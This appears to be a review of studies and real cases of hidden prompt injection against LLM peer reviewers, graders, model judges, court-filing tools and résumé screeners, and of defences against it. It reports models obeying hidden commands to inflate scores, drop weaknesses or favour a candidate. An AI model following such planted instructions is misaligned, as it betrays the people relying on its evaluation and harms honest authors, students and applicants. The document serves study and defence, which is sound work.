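All of these increases were statistically significant, but only the GPT-4o result covers a reasonable number of papers. The team also tested a fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4, but usage limits restricted them to a prompt meant to stop it from reviewing the paper. That prompt worked every time, but its success is little evidence of whether an author could have raised Claude's scores.

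Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, used far more papers (1,441 from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS) but mainly one model, GPT-5-mini. A general command like those in the preprints raised the average rating from 6.86 to 7.21 and barely changed the strengths and weaknesses that the model listed. Commands aimed at one part of the review had a larger effect. One made the model give a perfect 10, a score it never gave to clean papers, and another cut the list of weaknesses to a single item. Each worked in 30% of cases with GPT-5-mini, and in 57% and 81% of cases respectively with the older GPT-4o-mini.

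*LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, published in May 2026 by much the same team, counted how many of the papers a model had rated below 8 rose to 8 or more when one hidden command was added. These are the results for six of its 12 models.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
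| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 5,600 tests, ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These rates are higher than those in most earlier work.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* also quotes a 2024 result in which hidden text raised scores from 5.34 to 7.99. That result is too old to show how current models behave.

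### Why the results differ

Collu and colleagues conclude that the prompts found in preprints did not meaningfully affect peer review. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from one model and two papers. The command in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* was almost the same as the most common one in the preprints, and it promoted most of the low-rated papers when the reviewer was Gemini 3 Flash. A prompt that had no effect on GPT-4o could therefore have worked on a reviewer who used another model.

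GPT-4o also had little room to raise its scores in response to a request for a positive review, because it already gave clean copies of rejected papers an average of about 8 out of 10. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* avoids this problem by leaving out papers that already had an 8, but its rates then describe a different group of papers for each model. Gemini 3 Flash rated only 13.3% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, or about 40 papers, while GPT-5.4 rated 96% below 8. An author whose reviewer relied on Gemini would usually have got a high score without a hidden prompt.

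The same is true of GPT-5-mini. Its ratings of clean papers averaged 1.16 points higher than human reviewers' ratings, more than three times the increase from the general command. Accepting every ICLR paper that the model rated 5 or higher would have let in 479 of the 500 rejected papers in Zhu and colleagues' sample. Protecting these scores from manipulation would not have made them useful for deciding which papers to accept.

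The reviewer's instructions to the model also matter. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as the harshest member of a programme committee, the share of ICLR papers rated 8 fell from 50% to 7%. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* reports that hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Collu and colleagues suspect that the preprint prompts failed because they contradicted the reviewer's request, and wrote their own prompts to avoid this conflict.

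Their prompts also began with text imitating the markers that separate roles in a chat. They tested removing these imitation markers from two other prompts, one that made GPT-4o leave a detectable trace in its review and one that stopped it from reviewing at all. The success rate of the first fell from at least 90% to at most 5%, while the second still worked at least 80% of the time. Deleting imitation markers from submitted papers, as StruQ does with other documents, would therefore be an easy partial defence. They did not repeat the comparison for the prompts that raise scores.

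Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. Torrielli and colleagues report how often the model followed an instruction, which it could do without changing its recommendation.

Newer models, at least in the GPT family, resist simple commands better, but they may still be vulnerable to attacks that take more effort. GPT-5.4 rarely promoted a paper in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, yet in the SafeReview experiments, attacks developed against another model made GPT-5.4 wrongly accept many more papers. All these studies simulate the reviewer. Nobody knows whether a hidden prompt has ever got a paper accepted, because acceptance also depends on the other reviewers and on whoever makes the final decision.

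### Conference and publisher rules

The organisers of the machine-learning conference ICML took a stricter view in 2025 than *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, they called it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt intended to get a favourable review. They held authors responsible even though ICML had banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews. They compared the prompt to a bribe, which an author is guilty of offering even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. They also said that hidden prompts meant to detect AI use were acceptable.

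ICLR's 2026 policy likewise classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*.

The rules for reviewers vary more. NeurIPS 2026 bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research (The Transmitter, *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* found in July 2025 that the publishers Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. It also cites a 2024 survey of 100 leading medical journals, of which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance.

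A ban on uploading papers to chatbots reduces the number of chatbots a hidden prompt can reach, but the *Nature* survey suggests that many reviewers ignore such bans. Enforcing a rule against hidden prompts also requires a way to find them. When Collu and colleagues disguised the wording of one hidden prompt to evade a search for known phrases, GPT-4o still followed it in 79% of trials, down from 93%. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* recommends that journals compare the extracted text with the visible page when a paper arrives.

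### AAAI's official AI reviews

A conference that produces its own AI reviews can choose the model and control what it reads. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did this for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes it as the first major conference to generate AI reviews for all its live submissions. GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 each. Every paper also had at least two human reviewers in the first phase.

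Before the process began, AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) said that the system had safeguards to detect and flag hidden-prompt attacks, some using AI and some using conventional software, and that the organisers had tested it against known attacks. It did not explain how the safeguards worked. Biswas and colleagues later withheld the exact instructions given to the model, to make it harder for authors to write text that targets those instructions. This secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves other conferences with little to copy and no success rate by which to judge the safeguards.

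AAAI's system converted each paper into page images and used OCR to produce a text version. This was done to help the model read equations and tables, not to defend against hidden text. The model also received the original PDF, and according to OpenAI's documentation, its models process both the extracted text and the page images. Hidden text in the PDF could therefore still have reached the model unless another safeguard removed it. AAAI already had what it needed to compare the OCR text with the text in the PDF and flag any differences.

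After the reviews were finished, a second model checked them for problems such as offensive language, bias and missing sections, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The second model had no access to the papers, so it could not have detected hidden text in them or a serious flaw that a review had left out.

The strongest protection came from how AAAI used the AI reviews. They contained no scores or recommendations for an author to manipulate, and people made every decision. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but a manipulated review would probably have had limited influence. An author could still have benefited by getting the model to omit a weakness that the human reviewers also missed.

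The usual attack success rate doesn't apply when the system gives no score. A benchmark by Biswas and colleagues could provide an alternative. They inserted errors into published papers, producing 783 altered versions, and the AAAI system identified the error in 63.9% of them. Running the same test on copies that also contained a hidden prompt would show how many errors the prompt made the system miss.

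### How ICML caught AI-written reviews

ICML's 2026 organisers used hidden prompts to detect reviewers who had broken an agreement not to use AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers stated their preference, and the conference assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

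The organisers made a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF for any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who uploaded the file and pasted the chatbot's answer into the review form would submit both phrases without knowing their significance.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, whose team included Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair. Its main advantage over ordinary detectors of AI writing is that it makes no assumption about how people write. Suppose a human reviewer happens to use *m* phrases from a dictionary of *D*. If the organisers choose their pair at random and the reviewer hasn't seen it, the chance that both phrases appear in the review is

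*m*(*m* − 1) / *D*(*D* − 1).

Even if the reviewer used ten of the 170,000 phrases, the chance of wrongly flagging the review would be about three in a billion. A conference has tens of thousands of reviews, so it also needs the family-wise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging any of them. ICML calculated this as 0.0001 for reviews under Policy A. Rao and colleagues tested versions of the method on about 38,000 human-written reviews, with looser limits of 0.01 and 0.001, and found no false positives.

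In March 2026, ICML announced that it had detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. This was about 1% of all reviews. At such a low rate, false alarms are a problem for résumé detectors, but they were not a serious problem here because a coincidental match was so unlikely. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only commenting on it.

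ICML deleted the flagged reviews, removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged, and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The rejected papers belonged to 398 flagged "reciprocal reviewers", who reviewed in connection with a submission of their own. The other 108 flagged reviewers had no active submission in that role. ICML's first announcement wrongly linked the rejected papers to all 506.

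The penalty is open to question even if every flag was correct, because it also affected co-authors who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues say they were only enforcing a rule that the reviewers had accepted, not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

The method's recall is much less certain than its precision. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But a reviewer could remove the hidden text, rewrite the answer or use a model that ignored the instruction. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Rao and colleagues found that their approach still worked when reviewers paraphrased the AI's text, asked the model to look for hidden prompts or cut off the last page. But it can't detect a reviewer who reads the chatbot's answer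 and then writes the review from scratch. The 1% figure is therefore a minimum and mostly counts careless use.

### NeurIPS and the critics

Shah shared the method with the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, who also hid detection prompts in the papers they sent to reviewers. The Transmitter reported the reaction shortly before ICML met in July.

Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap presuming bad faith damages the trust between a conference and its reviewers. Auer also said that converting PDFs to Word documents made some of the prompts visible. Auer at first rejected a paper, believing its authors had hidden a prompt in it, but withdrew the rejection after finding another prompt in a second paper and reading about the practice online.

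In this case, the conference's own hidden prompts nearly caused a false rejection. The NeurIPS committee said that it was telling reviewers who asked about the prompts not to penalise the papers, but a reviewer could still reject a paper without asking. The organisers could tell all reviewers in advance that the conference adds hidden text. That would also warn the reviewers they want to catch, though at ICML the method still produced 795 detections after it became public.

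Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" and said that using them blames reviewers for the wider problems of peer review. She had seen the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her and in the conference's copy of her own paper. If NeurIPS used the same phrases for every paper, ICML's error calculation would not apply, because it assumes the phrases are drawn at random. The example phrases in The Transmitter are ordinary expressions that a human reviewer might well use. The committee declined to give details, saying that this would make the method less effective, so outsiders can't check the method's error rate.

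Shah replied that the approach is "viable and feasible" and had identified hundreds of reviewers who were using AI when they shouldn't have been. He also reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of colleagues who paste in AI-written reviews. ICML's case is stronger than NeurIPS's on trust, because its Policy A reviewers had a choice of rules and the organisers have published the method and the error rate.

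### A check that depends on the vulnerability

A detection prompt is itself an indirect prompt injection. It works only if the reviewer's chatbot reads and follows instructions that the reviewer can't see, and developers are trying to prevent both. A tool that reads only the page image would not receive the prompt. Software that strips hidden text would delete it, and a scanner like PhantomLint might report it as an attack by the authors.

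Better-trained models could also make the check useless. GPT-6 Astra, released after ICML's reviews were in, resisted almost all the indirect injections in OpenAI's internal test. If it is equally resistant to a harmless request to include two phrases, a conference will catch few reviewers who use GPT-6 Astra. But a model may be more likely to follow an instruction that fits the task its user has set. Collu and colleagues tested two detection prompts on the same two papers with GPT-4o and the newer o3. GPT-4o followed the first prompt in 93% of trials and the second in 35%, while o3 followed them in 100% and 99%. A conference therefore needs to test its prompts each year on the chatbots reviewers are likely to use.

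A conference can use both kinds of protection within its own systems if it scans each paper for hidden text on arrival, deals with anything the authors put there, and only then adds a detection prompt to the copy for human reviewers. An official AI reviewer would get the clean copy, without the detection prompt. If the organisers record what they added to each file, they can tell their own prompt from an author's when a reviewer reports one.

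Reviewers' own tools are harder to deal with. ICML put hidden instructions in every paper, so the instructions also reached the chatbots of Policy B reviewers, who were allowed to use AI to understand the papers. These reviewers need a model that ignores hidden text, because an author may have added it to mislead them. But if a Policy A reviewer secretly used the same model, it would also ignore ICML's instructions.

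## Grading, model comparison and legal documents

A school or examination board that uses a language model to grade work runs the model itself, so it can add defences. In peer review, the model often belongs to the reviewer and is outside the conference's control. A student who manipulates the grader successfully gains marks and sometimes a qualification. Automated graders were open to manipulation before language models. *GradingAttack* (2026) reports that researchers fooled earlier short-answer graders by padding wrong answers with adjectives and adverbs.

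### Essays and short answers

Li and colleagues tested five models on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers per question. They assumed the attacker was a student in an exam who could submit only once, didn't know the grading instructions and had to use the same inserted text for every question. They counted any rise in the mark as a success, and 56.9% of attacks succeeded on average with no defence.

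They then compared a warning in the grader's instructions with PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues had defeated with adaptive attacks. The table shows attack success rates for hand-written commands and for false examples of graded answers, which contain no direct command.

| Grader | Commands, warning | Commands, PIGuard | False examples, warning | False examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
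| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

The detector did better in every case, but the comparison makes it look better than it would in practice. When PIGuard flagged an answer, Li and colleagues gave that answer the mark it had received before the insertion. A school wouldn't have that mark, so a teacher would have to either grade the answer or remove the inserted text and run the grader again.

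Judging by its reported precision and recall, PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers contained hand-written commands, it would flag about 94 of those and 40 honest ones, few enough for teachers to check. A second detector, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the hand-written commands but only 3% of the false examples, so a school that tested it only on hand-written commands would badly overestimate its protection.

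Li and colleagues' warning changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%. Mu and colleagues' warning harmed honest job applicants far more, perhaps because it told the model to reject anyone who was cheating, whereas one of Li and colleagues' instructions told the grader to treat the answer as data.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) worked with essays from Estonia's national trial exams. As a small side experiment, they added a one-sentence command to 100 essays by 9th-grade students and had GPT-4.1 grade them with no protection against prompt injection. The total mark rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least two points, and one gained 16.

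GPT-4.1 graded each essay in nine steps, one for each criterion in the official marking scheme, and could award up to three points per step. At least six of the nine marks therefore had to rise to produce a gain of 16 points. Splitting the assessment into separate questions gave little protection here, because the same sentence influenced most of the answers.

In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people grade each essay and the student receives the average. A third person grades it if the two marks differ by more than 30%. If the exam board replaced one of the two markers with an unprotected model, an injection that added 6.43 points to the model's mark would raise the average by about 3.2 points. If the markers otherwise agreed, their marks would differ by about 24% of the scale, which is too little to bring in a third marker if the rule refers to the full scale.

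Karjus and colleagues expect that a person reading the essays would probably catch injections, and they suggest telling the model to ignore commands inside the submitted text, but they tested neither defence. They also argue that European law rules out automated grading of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. That control would protect against injection only if the person reads the essay, not just the model's mark.

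Both teams' results come from graders they built themselves, not from commercial grading products. AEGIS, the automatically improved warning for essay graders, is also still experimental.

### Student code

A student's program can contain text, such as comments, that a language model reads but that has no effect when the program runs. *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used such text to test nine models as graders of student programs in C, C++, Java and Python. An attack counted as successful if it raised the mark by more than 15% of the total available.

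For the class of attack reported in most detail, the average success rate ranged from 29.5% with GPT-5 Mini to 97.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. It was 71.6% with GPT-5 and 83.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rates also varied by programming language; GPT-5's was 62.1% for Python and 91.0% for C++.

An earlier study, *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025), reports a lower average success rate of about 31% across six models and 17 classes of attack. Even that figure probably overstates the effect of most of the attacks. Eight of the classes lowered the average mark, yet the study counts between 12% and 24% of the attempts in those classes as successes. It compared each manipulated mark with the correct mark under the marking scheme, so overly generous marking would count as a success even if the attack had no effect. One class, however, succeeded 88% of the time and raised marks sharply.

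Code has an advantage over essays because a school can run it. Sahoo and colleagues required every manipulated program to behave exactly like the original, so the insertions could not have changed the result of a unit test (an automatic check that a program gives the right output). If 70 of 100 marks came from unit tests, an injection could affect only the other 30. Sahoo and colleagues recommend flagging submissions where the model's mark and the test results differ widely. *How to Trick Your AI TA* suggests removing comments, limiting how far the model's mark can exceed the test result, and using a second model.

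Neither study tested its proposals. Removing comments would also be a problem in a course that gives marks for documentation, and unit tests give little basis for awarding partial credit to a half-finished program.

### Models that judge other models

Developers also use language models to compare the answers of other models, an arrangement called "LLM-as-a-judge". Here the submitter is a model whose developer gains from a higher place in a published ranking. Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it, because training that uses the judge's score as the reward can favour any text that raises the score, including text that merely fools the judge. The studies below are laboratory tests and do not show that a developer has cheated by manipulating a judge.

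*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on four tasks, with 200 trials for each model. Attacks succeeded between 25.3% and 45.7% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the two most robust models it highlights. Both models are now old, and the newer Claude and GPT judges in Subramanian's test were rarely misled.

The judge's instructions can matter as much as the model. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that robustness varied substantially with the prompt template, the fixed wording into which the operator inserts the answers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports a difference of up to 40 percentage points. Changing a template costs almost nothing, so an operator should test several before paying for further defences. Finished products also need testing, since *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* found Alibaba's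 PAI platform vulnerable too.

One proposed defence is a committee of judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* argues that filters can recognise injected commands by their wording, but that other manipulation calls for checking whether several models reach consistent verdicts. Suppose an attack fools each of three judges with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it fools a majority is

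3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 10% this is about 3%, a large improvement. For *p* = 30% it is 22%, and above 50% the committee is easier to fool than a single judge. Three judges also cost about three times as much as one.

It is optimistic to assume that the judges fail independently, since an attack developed against one model can also work on others, as in the SafeReview experiments. If the same text fools all three judges, using three triples the cost without adding protection. Judges from different developers should help more than three copies of one model, but the operator has to measure how often they fail together.

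Another option is to give the judge a reference answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to decide whether free-text answers to 3,565 exam-style questions matched the reference answers. The researchers tried padding the answers, hedging between several possibilities, and giving the right answer followed by a contradictory one. These tactics generally lowered the average score.

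Khatore and colleagues also compared two-way verdicts with continuous scores. On the harder set of questions, hedging succeeded in at most 9% of cases when the judge could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", but in 13% to 49% when it gave a score from 0 to 1. They conclude that the two-way verdict is more robust. Part of the difference comes from the definition of success, because a score had to rise by only 0.1, whereas a two-way verdict had to change from "incorrect" to "correct".

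The study tested no injected commands, so it does not show that a reference answer would stop one. A reference answer may help, as in code review, by giving the judge something to check a claim against. It is no use for essays or open-ended tasks with many good answers.

A fixed marking scheme is weaker protection. All the graders in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Karjus and colleagues had one, and inserted text still raised the marks they gave. The scheme specifies what to reward, but the model must also treat the student's text as having no authority to change the scheme.

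### The Connecticut court filing

Judges and opposing parties may use language models to summarise the documents a litigant files. In July 2026 a man representing himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut Superior Court case, filed two motions containing hidden instructions for any AI system reading the file to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling against him as an error.

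*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from the 6 August decision, in which the court found that the filings contained tiny white text. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that journalists at 404 Media downloaded the files from the court's website and found the text themselves.

The attempt did not affect any ruling. Judge Walter Spader Jr. wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, and that the attempt itself was the wrongdoing. The court found the attempt without a detector, after noticing that the motions had more blank space than the plaintiff's other filings and looking more closely.

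On 31 July the court ordered the plaintiff to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, a legal alert by the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, describes more hidden messages in his later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. The plaintiff said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems, which the judge did not believe, and that the later messages were a joke.

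The judge found no earlier American decision on the practice. Connecticut's recent rule on AI requires people to verify what a tool produces, which guards against invented citations but not against someone manipulating what the tool reads. He therefore relied on the court's general authority and the duty of honesty towards it. He took away the plaintiff's right to file electronically but let the case continue with paper filings.

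The penalty is also an effective technical defence, because white text does not show on white paper. A scan of the printed page contains only what a person could see. OCR run on an image of the page cannot pick up the hidden text, although Harris Beach Murtha warns that OCR reads text whatever its colour. A law firm worried about an opponent's electronic files could therefore protect its model in the same way.

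### Brazil's courts

Judge Spader drew on a Brazilian decision from May 2026, in which software did catch the hidden text. AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) reproduces a statement by the labour court that developed Galileu, an AI tool for Brazil's labour courts. When a court in the state of Pará used Galileu on a worker's petition, the tool found concealed instructions, alerted the user and excluded them from its processing. The judge in Pará examined the passage before deciding what to do.

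The instructions told an AI system to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. The defendant normally contests a petition, so the lawyers may have been targeting the employer's software rather than the court's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court fined the two lawyers about $16,000. OAB-MT, a state branch of Brazil's bar association, reports that their client still won part of the claim because the employer had not responded.

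Galileu is one of the few defences documented to have stopped a real attempt to manipulate an evaluator's input. But the account comes from the tool's developer and covers a single success, so it doesn't show how many attempts Galileu misses or how often it flags innocent documents.

In June 2026 Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, advised courts to prepare documents in a separate system before any language model reads them (*Nota Técnica n. 2635739*). That system would record the size, colour, contrast and position of each piece of text, and pass only the normally visible text to the model. It would also save the suspicious passages it removes, with the page and the reason for removal, because a court may need them as evidence of misconduct.

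According to the note, a filter on a model's output can stop a leaked password or block a summarising tool from issuing what looks like a ruling, but it can't reliably detect a summary that reads as impartial while leaving out one side's best argument. The CNJ therefore wants each statement in a summary to cite the page that supports it. It warns that human review may become a formality in a busy court unless the reviewer can see the sources and any suspicious passages.

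The CNJ does not report how well these recommendations work. Some courts and professional bodies have begun to act. In July, the state court of Acre (TJAC) endorsed a security protocol against prompt injection in legal work in its *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026). Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the bar association in Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated another alleged case.

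## Hiring in practice: protections in use, effects on applicants and legal duties

Brazil's courts have published advice on preparing a document before a model reads it. Most employers buy their screening software, so they depend on the vendor's protections, and vendors publish much less about these protections.

### What vendors disclose

hireEZ is the main exception, because it let researchers publish the design and measured precision of the two detectors it now uses. Indeed's staff have also published tests of several defences. But Akdemir and Levy were investigating whether language models suited one of the company's labelling tasks, so their results do not establish what Indeed runs on live applications.

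Lever's *Talent Fit AI Brief* describes a screener much like the ones in the experiments. The software removes identifying details from a résumé, then prompts another company's language model to compare the rest with the job description. The model returns a yes-or-no decision on fit, with an explanation. The brief explains how the supplier, Employ, tests for bias, but does not mention hidden text or injected instructions.

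It also says Employ normally won't tell customers when it switches models. Employ checks accuracy after a switch, but an employer that had tested the tool against manipulation wouldn't know its test results were out of date. In Roy and colleagues' audit, the same way of marking a résumé worked well on some models and failed on another.

Greenhouse's Talent Matching sorts applicants into categories such as "Strong" and "Limited". Greenhouse says that the tool never rejects or advances anyone by itself, and that a person must review any application it can't analyse. An outside auditor tests it for bias across ten protected characteristics, and Greenhouse publishes the results. Its FAQ does not mention résumés written to manipulate the tool.

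Greenhouse also sells fraud detection, but this looks for people who misrepresent their identity. According to Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* on fraud, it applies fixed rules to signals such as an applicant's phone number, email, IP address and location. Hidden text may also be one of the signals, but the full list is available only through the company's Trust Portal. Greenhouse must have some way of finding hidden text, since it has estimated that 1% of résumés contain a trick, but these guides don't describe it.

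A LinkedIn executive says in Computer Weekly's *LinkedIn touts agentic AI to slash recruitment time* that the company tests its AI agents for prompt injection before release, but gives no results. HiPeople's *Fraud Signals for AI Application Screening* lists detection of hidden or malicious prompts as a beta feature and says a check for excessive keywords will follow. The job platform hackajob says it does not extract keywords hidden in white text or use them in matching. Workday advertises agents that screen and prioritise candidates, and gives figures for time and money saved.

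None of these statements comes with an attack success rate or a false alarm rate. An outsider could measure these rates by sending manipulated résumés to real vacancies, but this could harm other applicants. A customer could avoid this harm by creating a dummy vacancy, submitting invented résumés with and without inserted text, and comparing the verdicts. It could repeat the test from time to time in case the model has changed. In *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, the law firm Mintz advises employers to ask vendors how they detect injections and hidden text.

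### Interviews credited to hidden text

Some applicants are convinced that hidden text works. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes an anonymous graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications. After adding hidden prompts, she got six interviews from about 30 applications, and a job. A consultant in London reported five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with hidden text, though at least one recruiter found the text and rejected him.

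If the graduate's two sets of applications were otherwise alike, chance would produce a split that favourable only about once in 200 times. But she sent them at different times, and nobody has established which employers used a language model or whether anything else about her applications had changed. Success stories are also more likely than failures to reach reporters and social media. If 1,000 people tried the same thing and it had no effect, about five would still see a result as favourable as hers.

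Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* repeats a similar Reddit story about getting an interview within 24 hours, and says that nobody knows whether the hidden text was the cause. The cause is also unknown in the other stories.

Sceptics also overstate their case. Talent Fit's process, as Lever describes it, is not far from simply sending résumés to a chatbot and asking whether the candidate is good, yet a source in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* is confident that very few companies do this. The source makes a stronger point that a recruiter can still read the résumé and decline to interview the person.

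### When several applicants try it

Nearly all experiments on résumé injection manipulate one résumé at a time. Baxi and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2026) also tested what happens when competing applicants manipulate theirs too.

The researchers gave each of two models an advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten invented résumés, and asked it to rank them from first to tenth without ties. The résumés shared a template, and their order changed in every round. All ten candidates met the advertised minimum of five years' experience, and the researchers measured quality only by years of experience.

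The inserted text was a single sentence near the top or bottom of the résumé that either praised the candidate or gave a command to favour them. The researchers measured how many places each résumé moved in the ranking when the sentence was added.

When all ten candidates had five years' experience and only one used the sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by an average of 4.2 places if the sentence was praise and 4.1 if it was a command. With GPT-4o-mini, the gains were 0.6 and 2.4. The DeepSeek figures are close to the maximum average gain of 4.5 places, which is the difference between the average rank in a group of ten, 5.5, and first place.

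The gain has to shrink as more people use the sentence, because there is only one first place. Suppose that *k* of the ten candidates use it and that it works perfectly, so they fill the top *k* places. Their average rank is then (*k* + 1)/2, and their average gain is

5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2.

If one of the ten applicants uses it, that applicant gains 4.5 places. The average gain per user falls to 2.5 places if five use it, one place if eight do, and zero if all ten do.

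The measured advantage fell even faster. With DeepSeek, almost none of the users improved their rank once about eight of the ten candidates used the sentence. If the sentence had still lifted all eight above the other two, more than half of them would have improved their rank. Baxi and colleagues explain that the sentence no longer distinguishes anyone when most résumés contain it. They found the same pattern when all the candidates had ten years' experience.

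### How a weaker candidate overtakes a stronger one

Baxi and colleagues then mixed five candidates who had ten years' experience with five who had five years'. The table shows the results when only one candidate used the sentence.

| Model | Experience of the user | Places gained, praise | Rank improved, praise | Places gained, command | Rank improved, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 years | 1.46 | 59.2% | 1.96 | 79.0% |
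| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 years | 3.04 | 41.0% | 6.50 | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 years | 0.11 | 13.6% | 1.03 | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 years | −0.04 | 6.8% | 2.64 | 45.6% |

The paper says that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones, but this understates the DeepSeek results with a command. Five candidates at the bottom of a group of ten have an average rank of 8, the worst possible. A gain of 6.5 places therefore put the weaker candidate at 1.5 or better on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

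Praise was less reliable but could have just as large an effect. It improved the weaker candidate's rank in only 41% of rounds with DeepSeek, but the average gain in those rounds must have been at least seven places. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's rankings.

With DeepSeek, stronger candidates who used a command had a lower success rate (79%), partly because one of the five would normally already be first and could not rise. This limits the rate to about 80%.

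So a difference in quality did not reliably protect the ranking, though it limited GPT-4o-mini's response to praise. A weaker candidate gets ahead when the model gives the sentence more weight than the evidence it is supposed to compare, and when few rivals use the same trick. Gains again shrank when several candidates from the same experience group used the sentence. The study did not vary the five-year gap or include anyone below the minimum requirement, so it can't show how large a difference would stop the sentence from working. It also covers only one job and two fairly old models, with no defences switched on.

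How often an applicant would be the only one depends on how common manipulation is. In a Greenhouse survey reported by Fortune (2025), 41% of US job seekers said they had used hidden text to try to get past AI filters, while Greenhouse detected a trick in roughly 1% of résumés. These figures are not directly comparable, because someone who has tried it once may usually send a clean résumé, and detectors miss some cases.

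If each applicant had a 1% chance of using hidden text, a manipulator in a group of ten would be the only one 91% of the time. If the chance were 41%, that would happen less than 1% of the time. At the rate that detectors find, most manipulators in small groups would get nearly the full benefit, so employers can't count on competition between manipulators to cancel out the advantage.

### Harm to honest applicants

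An applicant who rises in a ranking pushes others down. When one of the ten equal candidates used praise with DeepSeek, the other nine dropped by an average of less than half a place each. Even a drop that small can put an applicant below the cut-off for an interview. Baxi and colleagues did not model shortlists, so they did not measure how often this would happen.

An applicant displaced by someone with a manipulated résumé is unlikely to find out. Greenhouse lets employers export an applicant's match category and the reasons for it. This could help the applicant challenge a mistake in their own assessment, but it would not show that they were displaced in this way.

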